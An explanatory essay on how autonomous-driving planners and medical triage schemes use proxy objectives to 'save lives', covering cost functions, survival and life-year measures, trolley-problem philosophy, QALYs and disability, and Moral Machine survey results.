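# Proxy objectives in autonomous driving and medical triage: maximising lives saved and the harms it can permit

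## What a proxy objective is, and where driving and triage systems use one

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the goal people care about. For example, a school that wants educated pupils raises test scores, and a person who wants to be healthy counts steps. Proxies also guide decisions about physical danger. The software in a self-driving car scores a set of possible paths, follows the one with the best score, and repeats the process moments later. A hospital with too few intensive-care beds may rank its patients by a number that stands for their chance of survival. Both systems compute something narrower than safety or saving lives, which is how people usually describe their aim.

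An *objective* is the quantity that a system makes as large or as small as possible. Engineers call it a score or a reward when they want it large and a cost when they want it small, and changing the sign turns one into the other. A *constraint* is a limit that an option must meet whatever its score. A *trade-off* arises when getting more of one good thing means getting less of another. The objective then determines how much of one to give up for the other, for example how much extra delay is acceptable for a given gain in comfort. A constraint can't be traded in this way, so no gain in comfort makes up for leaving the road. A *priority order* ranks rules so that a lower rule counts only among options that do equally well on the higher ones.

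Many scores depend on a forecast, and a predictive model can only learn to forecast an outcome that somebody has recorded, called its *target variable*. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with the "construct", which is what the developer meant to predict. For example, a court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime if released. Nobody observes crime directly, so developers use re-arrest, and over-policing means that Black people are more exposed to arrest. A model can therefore forecast re-arrest very well and still misjudge the risk of crime. Wang and colleagues think some such mismatch is nearly always present, and that it does more damage when the number is used to decide one person's case than when a social scientist averages it over thousands of people.

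Their subject is machine learning used to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. This definition excludes a driving planner and a triage score that a doctor adds up by hand. The argument about targets still covers both, because it applies whenever a recorded number stands in for something that wasn't measured.

### Two different failures

An objective can fail by mismeasuring the goal. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* studies a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the true goal depends on many features of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so increasing one feature eventually means reducing another. Under these assumptions, maximising the proxy reduces every omitted feature to its lowest possible value.

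Neth's small example has two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True value is *x* + *y*, and the budget is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best point within the budget has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone gives about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a slight gain for someone who started with 2 of each, a total of 4, so a crude proxy can still beat doing nothing. Whether it does depends largely on how far the neglected feature can fall.

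An objective can also measure the goal well and still favour an act that wrongs a particular person. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes a self-driving car between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right makes the car's occupants safer and the cyclist less safe. Suppose, using invented figures, that the expected harm (the probability of an injury multiplied by its severity) is 5 for the occupants and 3 for the cyclist if the car stays in the middle, and 1 and 6 if it moves right. The total falls from 8 to 7, so a planner that minimises the total moves right, doubling the cyclist's expected harm to protect the occupants. People can disagree about whether this wrongs the cyclist, and better sensors would not settle the disagreement, because the numbers are already correct. The trolley problem, where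 diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and spares five, is a famous example of the same kind.

The two failures need different fixes. Better data or a better target variable can fix a mismeasured goal. When maximising an accurate measure still allows a wrong, preventing it requires a constraint or a different rule for the *risk distribution*, which is how a manoeuvre's total risk is divided among the people on the road.

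One could object to separating them at all because, as Neth points out, the true goal can include as much fairness and justice as anyone likes. The cyclist's complaint would then be about one more feature that the proxy left out, and only mismeasurement would remain. This is formally right, but the separation is still useful if we take the goal as the designers stated it. If they set out to minimise total harm, the planner did what they asked, and the cyclist is objecting to the goal. Somebody also has to decide how much the unfairness should count, and that cannot be measured.

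### How driving software chooses a manoeuvre

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five stages in the standard modular design for self-driving cars. Sensors collect raw data, and a perception stage finds the objects and lanes in it. A prediction stage estimates where other road users are going, a planning stage picks a path for the car, and a control stage turns that path into steering and braking. The alternative, end-to-end design, trains one network to turn sensor data directly into driving commands, which makes its decisions harder to explain.

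The relevant choice happens in planning, where a common method is to generate many candidate trajectories, or paths with timing attached, and then score them. One rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, combines five target speeds with three positions across the lane to produce 15 candidates, and simulates each one forward. Some end-to-end systems work similarly. The planner in *SparseDriveV2* (2026) starts from a fixed vocabulary of trajectories, scores each one using sensor data, and selects the one with the highest score.

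Geisslinger's thesis describes the usual cost function as a weighted sum of cost terms. It lists twelve common terms, including distance to obstacles, jerk (abrupt change in acceleration), energy use, path length and distance from the lane centre, but none of them counts people. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) covers systems that learn to drive by trial and error, and sorts the driving terms in their rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, which is the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designs raise the penalty with the car's speed or vary it by who or what the car hits, which is about as close as these rewards come to counting lives.

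In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) publish the weights that set the trade-off in their driving system. The system takes one proposal from each of two planners and rejects any that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds. If both fail, the car makes an emergency stop. Proposals that pass are scored, with a score of zero for, for example, a path entirely off the drivable area. For safe paths, the score is a weighted average, with weights of 7 for time to collision, 5 for progress and 2 for comfort.

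Consider two invented paths, both perfectly comfortable and both clear of the safety checks. On the cautious path, no collision is predicted within three seconds (time-to-collision score 1.0), but the car makes little progress (0.4). It scores (7 × 1.0 + 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 1.0) / 14, or 0.79. The brisk path has a time to collision of 2.4 seconds (0.8) and good progress (0.9), so it scores 0.86. The planner takes the brisk path even though it rates that path as closer to a crash. This trade-off is deliberate. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes the task as avoiding collisions without yielding so much that the car gets nowhere. The safety constraint reduces collisions separately from the score. In tests on nuPlan, a benchmark of simulated driving scenes, each planner alone caused 25 at-fault collisions, and the shared check with its harder emergency brake cut that to 16.

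Badly chosen terms and weights produce stranger results. Many designs use speed or distance travelled as a proxy for progress, so a car can earn reward while driving away from its destination. Abouelazm and colleagues also repeat a case from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the road. The car receives a small penalty for every step it waits and a fixed penalty for crashing, so a long enough wait is penalised more than a crash. Nobody intended this trade-off, which comes from mismeasuring how much worse a crash is than a delay.

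Deployed systems have a similar outline, as far as their makers describe them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectories. The model is trained to make driving safe, comfortable and compliant. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Neither post gives weights, so an outsider cannot tell from them how the company weighs a second of delay against a closer pass.

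### What triage ranks by

*Triage* means sorting patients by urgency or priority when staff cannot treat them all at once. The word covers practices with quite different objectives.

Routine emergency triage ranks patients by urgency. A nurse using the Emergency Severity Index, for example, assigns a level from 1 (most acute) to 5, based on how the patient presents, what resources the patient will probably need and the nurse's own judgement. Everyone gets treatment eventually, so the ranking determines who waits. Machine-learning triage systems may still be described as ranking by urgency, but their models predict something else. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Mohamed, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies whose models predicted outcomes such as hospital admission, death within two days, or a stay of under four hours.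 These outcomes are target variables that stand in for the underlying construct, urgency. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes that there is no accepted gold standard for how urgent a case truly was. Researchers therefore also judge triage tools against outcomes like admission. But admission does not always reflect urgency, because a hospital may admit a frail patient with a minor illness when nobody is at home to help, and may discharge someone whose emergency it fixed in an hour.

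When an emergency leaves too few beds, staff or machines to treat everyone, hospitals turn to *crisis standards of care*, allocation rules that mostly rank patients by prognosis. Wilkinson's *Frailty Triage* (2020) reports that 25 of 26 US ventilator policies endorsed giving priority to patients with the best chance of survival. The usual proxy for that chance is the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which measures how badly six organ systems are failing. A score above 11 has been associated with a predicted mortality of 90%, and UK pandemic guidance from 2009 recommended against admitting patients that ill. Wilkinson distinguishes the chance of survival from how long a survivor will live and the quality of that life. Using length of survival to set priority is more contested, though Wilkinson defends it.

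Donor organs are always in short supply and, unlike hospital beds, cannot be reused for the next patient. A scheme can rank the waiting list by urgency, by expected survival after the transplant, or by how much the transplant would improve survival. The UK uses the last of these for donor livers. Wang and colleagues discuss a proposed score for kidneys, Life Years from Transplant, which relies on predicting how long each patient would live after a transplant. They worry that the score would give people with kidney disease a reason to take less care of their kidneys, because patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would stand a better chance of a transplant.

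### One bed, three patients

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and three patients who could use it. The figures below are invented and, for simplicity, assume that each patient who survives would live the same number of years with or without the bed.

| Patient | Survival without the bed | Survival with it | Added chance | Years ahead | Life-years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
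| A | 10% | 60% | 0.50 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 60% | 95% | 0.35 | 40 | 14 |
| C | 2% | 30% | 0.28 | 30 | 8.4 |

If the hospital ranks patients by urgency, C gets the bed, because C will almost certainly die without it. If it ranks them by survival with treatment, B gets the bed. Neither ranking saves the most lives on average. B would probably survive on the ward, so the bed does more for A, whose chance of survival rises by 50 percentage points. The expected number of survivors among the three is 1.22 if A gets the bed, 1.07 if B does and 1.00 if C does. If the hospital ranks by *life-years gained* (the added chance of survival multiplied by the years ahead), B gets the bed again.

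"Saving the most" therefore requires a choice of measure, and the measures can disagree even when every forecast is exactly right. The length of time over which the hospital counts can also decide whether A or B gains more. Over five years, the window in the UK liver scheme, A gains 2.5 life-years and B gains 1.75. B gains more than A once the window is longer than about eleven and a half years.

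The example also applies to the crisis policies. Wilkinson writes that preferring patients with the highest chance of survival means saving more lives. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients*, a French study, describes COVID-19 schemes as favouring the highest probability of *benefit*, also to save more lives. Chance of survival and probability of benefit are different quantities, and in the table they select different patients. They are equal when nobody survives without treatment, which may be nearly true of patients who cannot breathe without a ventilator.

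It is much less true of intensive care in general. In *ICU physicians’ and internists’ survival predictions for patients evaluated for admission*, doctors estimated each patient's chance of survival in intensive care and on an ordinary ward. The intensive-care physicians thought that 31.4% of the patients would do no better in intensive care, while the internists thought this of only 11.9%. So two groups of doctors can differ widely on the added chance of survival, which is the number that tracks lives saved.

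Records do not easily settle such differences, because they only show what happened to patients under the care they got. Wilkinson notes that the frail patients whom doctors admit to intensive care are probably unlike the ones they turn away, so survival among the first group is a poor guide to survival among the second. The same problem misled a model described by Wang and colleagues, which learned from hospital data that patients with asthma had a lower risk of readmission. Their risk was lower because doctors tended to send them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that used the model's forecast to decide who could manage without intensive care would have turned away patients who had been benefiting from it.

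## Thought experiments on whether saving more lives can justify harming someone

Philosophers use thought experiments to ask what someone may do in an invented case with fixed facts. The best-known ones about saving lives specify how many people will die under each option, which rules out forecasting errors. If killing one person to save five still seems wrong, the objection is to maximising the number of survivors.

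### Trams, surgeons and footbridges

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose which of two tracks it takes. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Foot thought it clear that the driver should steer towards the one. She compared this with the case of a judge facing rioters who will kill five hostages unless somebody dies for a crime. The real culprit is unknown, but the judge could save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. If the rule is to save the most lives, the judge should do this for the same reason that the driver should steer towards the one. Most people are appalled by the idea, and Foot pointed out that the corruption of justice can't be the whole reason, since it is just as horrifying if a private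 individual kills the innocent man and passes him off as the criminal.

Foot's medical cases follow the same pattern. In one, a patient needs a hospital's whole supply of a drug to survive, and five others need a fifth of it each. Foot would give it to the five. But she did not think doctors should be allowed to kill someone to make a serum from the body, even to save several patients.

One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to aim at it. The tram driver's plan still works if the man on the track finds a foothold on the tunnel wall and survives, whereas the judge's plan fails unless his victim dies. Foot once found this explanation convincing but gave it up, partly because of another case. In it, a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process releases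 lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom the staff cannot move. Making the gas still seems wrong, even though the sixth patient's death would be only a side effect.

Foot's own explanation distinguishes negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to help them, and she thought negative duties were generally stricter. The tram driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The doctor with the scarce drug is choosing whom to help, so she should help as many as possible. The judge, the serum makers and the gas makers would injure one person to help others. Foot did not claim that this is wrong no matter how many lives depend on it.

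Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, found a case that this explanation does not fit. The driver has fainted, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends the trolley away from five people and towards one. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, so by Foot's reasoning one who throws the switch injures one person to help five. Yet Thomson thought the bystander may throw it. She also thought that a surgeon may not cut up a healthy young man in for a check-up, even though his organs would save five patients, and that someone on a footbridge may not push a fat man into the trolley's path to stop it. All three acts leave one person dead and five alive, so a rule of maximising lives favours all three.

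An obvious difference between the cases seems to be that the surgeon uses the young man. Thomson tested for this by asking whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished beforehand. The bystander could, but the surgeon and the person on the footbridge could not. In another version of the bystander's case, the side track loops back to the five, and only the body of the man on it will stop the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs him there too, yet Thomson could not believe that a little extra track made a major moral difference.

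Thomson proposed instead that one may make something that already threatens five people threaten one person, provided the means of doing so do not themselves violate an important right of that person. The surgeon fails the first condition because organ failure threatens the five, while the young man is threatened by a different danger, the surgeon's knife. Pushing the fat man meets the first condition but fails the second, since pushing people off bridges violates their rights even if they land unhurt. Thomson admitted that she did not see clearly why only redirecting a threat should be exempt. Explanations of the verdict on the surgeon have changed more than the verdict itself. She later changed her mind about rejecting Foot's solution, and *Thomson's Trolley Problem* argues that this change was a mistake.

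### Why not commit one wrong to prevent five?

Thomson borrowed Ronald Dworkin's slogan that rights "trump" utilities, meaning that producing the best total is not enough to justify violating a right. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) calls such limits side constraints, which restrict what an agent may do whatever good would come of it. Nozick contrasted them with a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimise the number of violations. Someone with that aim would kill an innocent person to prevent five murders, which a side constraint would forbid.

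Nozick acknowledged that if murder is so terrible, it seems irrational to forbid one that would prevent five others. He answered that no larger being gains when one person suffers for the benefit of others. There are only separate people, each with one life. But the five victims also have only one life each, so a critic can accept Nozick's point about separate lives and still want fewer people to be killed.

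Thomson replied that if a villain threatens to kill five people unless you kill one, your options are to kill one or to let the villain kill five. Killing five is worse than killing one, but it isn't one of your options. She applied this even to a surgeon who poisoned his five patients to inherit from them and now repents. If they die, he will have murdered five people, but he still may not cut up the young man to reduce the number to one. This also suggests that the constraint has little to do with limiting one's own wrongdoing.

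Foot also argued that if only the number of lives mattered, a murderer known to keep his promises could make it your duty to kill an innocent person by threatening to kill two others unless you did. A consequentialist, who judges acts or rules by their results, can partly agree that you should refuse, because people have less reason to threaten someone who never gives in.

The two views would lead to different software. A planner that adds a penalty for each violation will commit one violation to avoid five if the forecast probability of avoiding them is high enough, whereas a planner with a constraint against violations will not.

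### The survival lottery

*The Survival Lottery* (Harris, 1975) carefully defends a scheme for killing healthy people to save others. It assumes that surgeons have perfected organ transplants. Two patients, Y and Z, are dying because Y needs a heart, Z needs lungs, and no organs are available. They propose that everyone receive a lottery number. Whenever transplants could save two or more people and there were no organs from natural deaths, a computer would pick a healthy person at random, and doctors would kill that person for the organs.

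The lottery is appealing because it can improve everyone's prior chance of survival, including that of the people whom the computer later selects. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people in a population of 100,000 die each year for want of an organ, and that one donor can save five of them. The lottery kills ten people and saves fifty, so each person's average yearly risk of dying from either the lack of an organ or the lottery falls from 50 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000.

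This argument is stronger than the bare claim that five lives are more than one. Consequentialists usually say that surgeons must not kill patients for their organs because people would stop trusting doctors and avoid hospitals. That objection does not apply to the lottery, since no doctor chooses the victim and avoiding hospitals gives no protection. Harris accepted that seizing unwilling donors would cause terror and distress, though Y and Z would reply that their own deaths are distressing too. He also thought the chance of being selected might be smaller than the existing risk of dying on the roads, which worries few people.

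Critics can object that the lottery aims at a death, while a doctor who fails to save Y and Z need not. Harris (1978) attributes this objection to Hanink. The original article already contains a reply, which is that Y and Z only want the organs and would be delighted if artificial ones worked as well. Foot had earlier mocked this kind of answer. In her example, potholers trapped behind a fat man in the mouth of a cave blow him up with dynamite, then explain that they didn't want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces.

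A consequentialist can also reject the lottery because of its effects. In *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, Singer (1977) had little sympathy with the idea that killing one is worse than letting four die, and suggested that a voluntary version, with members who knew the risks, would answer objections about rights. But he worried that people would stop looking after themselves. Someone who ruined his heart by overeating could get a new one from somebody healthier, and most donors would be healthy because damaged organs are no use. Harris wanted to exclude people who had brought their illness on themselves, but Singer thought nobody could separate them from the rest without regulating food, work, driving and sport.

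The strength of this objection depends on numbers that Singer did not have. With five recipients per donor, the need for organs would have to rise fivefold before the lottery killed as many people as organ failure used to kill, though with two recipients per donor it would only have to double. The objection does not apply if the illness has nothing to do with how people live. Someone who would still refuse to kill the donor in that case must have a reason other than the long-run death rate.

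### Whether five deaths are worse than one

Foot and her consequentialist critics agree that the scarce drug should go to the five. Taurek (1977) rejected this in *Should the Numbers Count?*. He supposed that the drug belongs to the patient who needs the whole dose, whom he called David. Few people would say that David must give it up and die so that five strangers can live. If told that five deaths would be worse than one, David could ask, "Worse for whom?" Each death is worse for the person who dies. None of the five would lose more than David would, and nobody would suffer all five losses.

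Taurek argued that if David may use his drug to save himself rather than five others, then another owner of the drug may also save David. An owner with no special attachment to any of the six could toss a coin, giving each a 50% chance of survival. Taurek would do this even if the choice were between fifty people and one. With five against one, tossing a coin would save three people on average, two fewer than treating the five.

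*Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) rejects the inference that because David may save himself instead of a larger group, everybody else may save him instead of them. Most people think you may give priority to your own life or your own arm, but this is a permission to favour yourself. It doesn't follow that a third party, who loses nothing either way, may save a stranger's arm over another stranger's life. Parfit also argued that suffering can be added up across people. Fifty headaches can involve more suffering than one migraine, whether one person has them all or fifty people have one each. On his view, each person counts for one, and "that is why more count for more", so saving the larger group is compatible with equal concern for everyone.

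Parfit allowed that one might put sparing one person a very large harm before sparing any number of people much smaller harms, perhaps because that person would otherwise be worst off. One could hold this view and still save a million people rather than one when the harms are equal. A designer could therefore count deaths without letting a great many bruises outweigh a death. A planner that minimises total expected harm would let enough bruises outweigh a death, unless someone sets the severity scale to prevent it.

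Other arguments for saving the five do not add their losses together. T. M. Scanlon and Frances Kamm both start from a choice between saving one person and saving another, where the two claims balance, and then add a second person to one side. If the rescuer still treats the choice as a tie, the added person can complain that their life made no difference to the decision. The extra claim should therefore break the tie. Michael Otsuka objected that it does so only in combination with the claim it joins, so the argument may still rely on adding claims together. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, traces part of this dispute to different ideas of what it means to compare people's claims in pairs.

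Someone who accepts that numbers count can still favour tossing a coin to decide which group to save in some cases. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* suggests that when one group has 1,000,000 people and the other has 1,000,001, giving everyone an equal chance of being saved may be worth more than the extra life.

Taurek's concession about public resources matters more for hospitals. He imagined a Coast Guard captain who can evacuate either the many people at the north end of a volcanic island or the few at the south end. The ship belongs to all of them. If nobody knows in advance where they will be, they can all agree to a policy of saving the larger number, because it gives each of them the best chance. But if some always live in the south, they know that the policy would save the northerners instead of them. This argument for maximising lives saved therefore works only when people have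 roughly equal chances of being in the larger group.

### Taking a ventilator from one patient for another

Suppose a patient on a ventilator has a 20% chance of surviving with it, and a new arrival would have a 70% chance. Neither can live without it. Moving the ventilator to the new arrival raises the expected number of survivors from 0.2 to 0.7. The figures would be the same if both patients had arrived together and the ventilator were not in use, but many people who would then give it to the patient with the better chance hesitate to take it from a patient already using it.

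The trolley principles conflict on whether a ventilator may be moved between patients. Foot said that a hospital could not devote a whole ward to one dangerously ill person when ambulances were bringing in the victims of a crash, which suggests that moving the ventilator is a choice about whom to help. But she also distinguished between failing to prevent something and removing an obstacle that holds it back, as when someone pulls a plug and lets the water out. Switching off a ventilator looks more like pulling the plug, and she set that kind of case aside.

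The doctor passes Thomson's vanishing test. If the first patient disappeared, the machine would still save the second, so the doctor isn't using anyone as the transplant surgeon does. But Thomson's exemption for redirecting a threat doesn't apply, because the threat to each patient comes from their own illness. If switching off the machine counts as killing the first patient, the second patient's better prospects would not excuse it.

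Much then depends on what claim the first patient has to the machine. If the patient owned it, taking it would be like taking David's drug, which Taurek called murder. If the hospital owns it, the patient's claim depends on what the hospital has led them to expect. Thomson imagined a mayor who invites convalescents to picnic on a disused track and guarantees that no trolley will ever come that way. She thought that the mayor may not then turn a trolley onto one of them to save five. A hospital that lets patients believe the machine is theirs for as long as they need it is in a similar position. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues defended reallocation during the pandemic in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020, and said that hospitals should warn patients of the possibility on admission. With a warning, the hospital no longer breaks a promise, but a patient who has no other hospital to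 go to hasn't really agreed to reallocation.

Elizabeth Anscombe doubted that doctors must move resources to save more people. In *Who is Wronged?*, her reply to Foot, three people are operating a machine that keeps one patient alive, and somebody could call them away to help several others. Anscombe thought either choice acceptable. She argued that if a drug or machine goes to someone who needs it, none of the others can say that it was owed to them. However, she assumed that the staff were about as likely to save the one as the several, so her example does not settle a choice between a 20% and a 70% chance of success.

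A consequentialist might still forbid reallocating ventilators if it made patients afraid to go on one at all. In favour of reallocation, anyone who might one day need a ventilator has a better chance of survival, judged in advance, if machines are moved to where they do the most good. The exception is people with severe lung disease, who may already know that their prospects will nearly always be the poorer ones. They are in the same position as those at the south end of Taurek's island.

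### Life-years, quality of life and disability

Counting life-years sharpens the disagreement, especially when those years are weighted by quality. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in worse health as less. Suppose treatment would give each of two patients another 20 years, but one has a permanent disability that the scale rates at 0.8. Saving that patient yields 16 QALYs and saving the other yields 20. A hospital that maximises QALYs would give the disabled patient lower priority, although both would live equally long after treatment and both want to live.

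In the 1980s, Harris used the term "double jeopardy" for cases where someone who has already had the bad luck of a disability then has a lower claim to life-saving treatment because of it. He believed that people who want to go on living have an equal claim to do so, whatever the length or quality of the life ahead of them.

Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson defended QALYs in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 1995. They argued that self-interested people who did not know whether they would be disabled would want treatment to go where it would bring the greatest amount of good life, since that gives each of them the best prospects overall. Harris replied that the value of a life does not vary with its quality or expected length, so people in that position need not prefer the rule that yields the most QALYs.

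The prior-chance argument seems weaker here than in the lottery. Ignorance of who will lose the lottery is partly real, because a computer has yet to draw the number, but in the QALY case it is imaginary, because many disabled people already know which group they are in. Taurek's southern islanders could have made the same complaint. Parfit, discussing pain, thought that people who have already suffered more have a stronger claim to relief, which suggests a reason to give disabled people priority instead. Applying this to disability assumes that the disability has made the person's life worse, which many disabled people would dispute.

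That dispute is about whether the 0.8 is accurate. If it comes from healthy people guessing what disability is like, it may be wrong, and asking disabled people could correct it. Harris's objection would apply even if the figure were right.

### Whether a crash resembles a trolley case

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, describe a self-driving car carrying five passengers when a heavy truck suddenly leaves its lane and heads straight for them. All five will die unless the car swerves onto the pavement, where it will kill an elderly pedestrian. The numbers match Foot's tram case, but her principle seems to forbid swerving, because the truck is what threatens the passengers and the car would injure one person to rescue five. Thomson's 1985 proposal also seems to forbid it, because the truck never threatens the pedestrian, and the car does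 so only if it swerves. If the car's own brakes had failed as it approached five pedestrians, both principles would let it steer towards one, but a planner that only counts deaths treats the two emergencies as the same.

Nyholm and Smids think that the comparison with trolley cases is misleading. In a trolley case, one person decides on the spot, knowing a few facts for certain, and questions of blame are set aside. Groups of people decide in advance how a driverless car will respond to a range of situations, and they have to work with probabilities and deal with moral and legal responsibility. Prior duties also matter. Thomson observed that a trolley driver, unlike a bystander, is in charge of the vehicle and responsible for the safety of its passengers and anyone it might hit. A company that operates driverless cars is surely closer to the driver than to the bystander.

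Deciding in advance does not solve the problem. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, describes a self-driving ambulance that Kamm imagined in 1996. Its makers must program it either to always prioritise reaching the hospital quickly, even if it hits pedestrians on the way, or to never do so. The first program might save more lives overall, and anyone could turn out to be the patient or the pedestrian. As in the survival lottery, the question is whether that could justify the program.

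Other critics doubt that the dilemma can arise. Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, summarises Johannes Himmelreich's 2018 argument that a car with enough control to choose its victim probably has enough control to avoid the crash. Himmelreich also thought that trolley cases present the problem as one person's choice, when it is really the political problem of finding rules that people who disagree can accept. Davnall goes further in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, arguing from vehicle dynamics that the best response is always an emergency stop.

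Even if Davnall is right about braking in emergencies, someone still has to decide where the car should drive the rest of the time. Krügel, drawing on Noah Goodall, gives the example of a car's position within its lane. Moving away from a cycle lane makes a collision with a cyclist less likely and a collision with oncoming traffic more likely. Suppose a small shift lowers the chance of killing a cyclist by 3 in 100 million each time a car passes one, and raises the chance of killing someone in an oncoming car by 1 in 100 million. Over a billion passes, the shift would save about 30 cyclists and kill about 10 other people. Whoever sets the lane position has therefore traded some deaths for others, even though no single car faces a trolley case.

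This recreates the arithmetic of the trolley problem but only some of its moral features. Nobody picks out a victim, and the cyclists would survive even if the 10 people who die weren't there. Foot thought it acceptable to raise a country's level of education even if statistics predicted more suicides as a result. Most people accept policies of this kind, so the horror they feel at the footbridge case doesn't extend to lane positions. The question of who bears the risk still applies, though. Someone who cycles everywhere and never rides in a car gains nothing from a policy that protects passengers by putting cyclists at greater risk.

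Nyholm and Smids also suspected that moral judgements about risk differ in kind from judgements about certain death. Krügel and Matthias Uhl tested this on 1,011 Americans. When the five people on the track were certain to die, 92% of participants would divert the trolley towards the one, and when the five had a 1% chance of escape, 91% would. Support then declined gradually, to 49% when the five had an 80% chance of escape. At that point the expected number of deaths is one on either track, so we would predict an even split if people were roughly minimising expected deaths. The result is evidence against a sharp break between certainty and risk, at least in the switch case. It doesn't show whether small odds would make people more willing to push someone off a footbridge.

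### How much weight the verdicts can bear

All these arguments rely at some point on a reaction to a case. In *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation*, Simkulet (2013) repeats the philosopher Don Marquis's warning that moral intuitions are unreliable in strange cases. He finds the footbridge case very strange because it is hard to imagine a man heavy enough to stop a trolley yet easy to push off a bridge. Harris wondered whether we would still be confident that the lottery is wrong after visiting a society where everyone accepted it and it visibly saved lives. In a 2020 passage that Nyholm discusses, Harris also objected to the Moral Machine, a huge online survey about whom a crashing car should spare, arguing that gut reactions to cartoons should not settle matters of life and death.

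These doubts apply to some uses of thought experiments more than others. A single case can show that a person who condemns the surgeon does not believe that saving the most lives is all that matters. It can also isolate the feature behind the person's reaction, as the loop case did with the idea of using someone. It does not settle whether the reaction is correct, and Harris and Singer rejected the reaction and kept the principle of saving the most lives. Nyholm recommends combining several methods in ethics, and thinks the trolley comparison is useful even where it fails, because finding out why it fails shows what matters in real crashes.

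The cases also don't establish how many lives must be at stake to justify harming someone. Foot left open the possibility that injuring one person could be right if enough lives depended on it, and Nozick left open whether side constraints hold in a catastrophe. Neither gave a number, so an engineer who wants a system to drop a constraint in a disaster would have to choose it.

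## Surveys of what the public wants cars and hospitals to prioritise

Over the past decade, psychologists and economists have surveyed people, sometimes millions of them, on the kinds of cases philosophers usually judge for themselves when testing a principle. They wanted to know whether the public thinks cars and hospitals should save the most lives, and which other factors people think should matter. The answers depend a good deal on which options a survey offers.

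### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016, shows visitors a self-driving car that cannot avoid a fatal crash and asks what the car should do. The car can either stay on course and kill one group of characters or swerve and kill another. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes children, doctors, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

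Visitors answer 13 dilemmas in a session. One is random, and two focus on each of six contrasts: more lives or fewer, young or old, human or pet, male or female, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The website also randomises which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This lets the researchers estimate each factor's effect separately. They measure the difference between how often people spare characters with a trait and how often they spare characters with the opposite trait, averaged over all other factors. For age the difference was 49 percentage points, so people spared the young about three times in four.

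The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People also favoured pedestrians who crossed legally and, less strongly, women, fit people and people of high status. Nearly half a million visitors filled in a questionnaire about themselves, and none of the six characteristics the researchers examined, such as income, religion or politics, reversed any of these preferences. People therefore wanted the car to consider more than the number of lives saved.

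Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, which also had unusually strong preferences for sparing women and fit people. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists country scores on a scale from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest. For sparing the larger group, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0. Because the scores are relative, Japanese respondents may still have preferred to spare the larger group.

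The visitors were volunteers who had found the website, and Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want. They also acknowledged that the dilemmas are technologically unrealistic because everyone's identity and fate are certain. A real car has to estimate both, and no sensor can detect whether a pedestrian is a doctor or has a criminal record. This objection is weaker for age, since a camera can often tell a child from an adult. German ethics rules from 2017 would still prohibit using age, which conflicts with one of the survey's strongest results.

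### Letting people say that a trait should not count

The Moral Machine also gave visitors no way to say that a trait should be ignored. Someone who thought a car should never consider gender still had to choose between killing the man and killing the woman.

Later studies added other options. In three experiments on crashes in which a car could save either one person or many, Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026) found robust support for a rule that gives passengers and pedestrians an equal chance of survival. This is in effect Taurek's coin toss, which saves fewer people on average than always saving the larger group.

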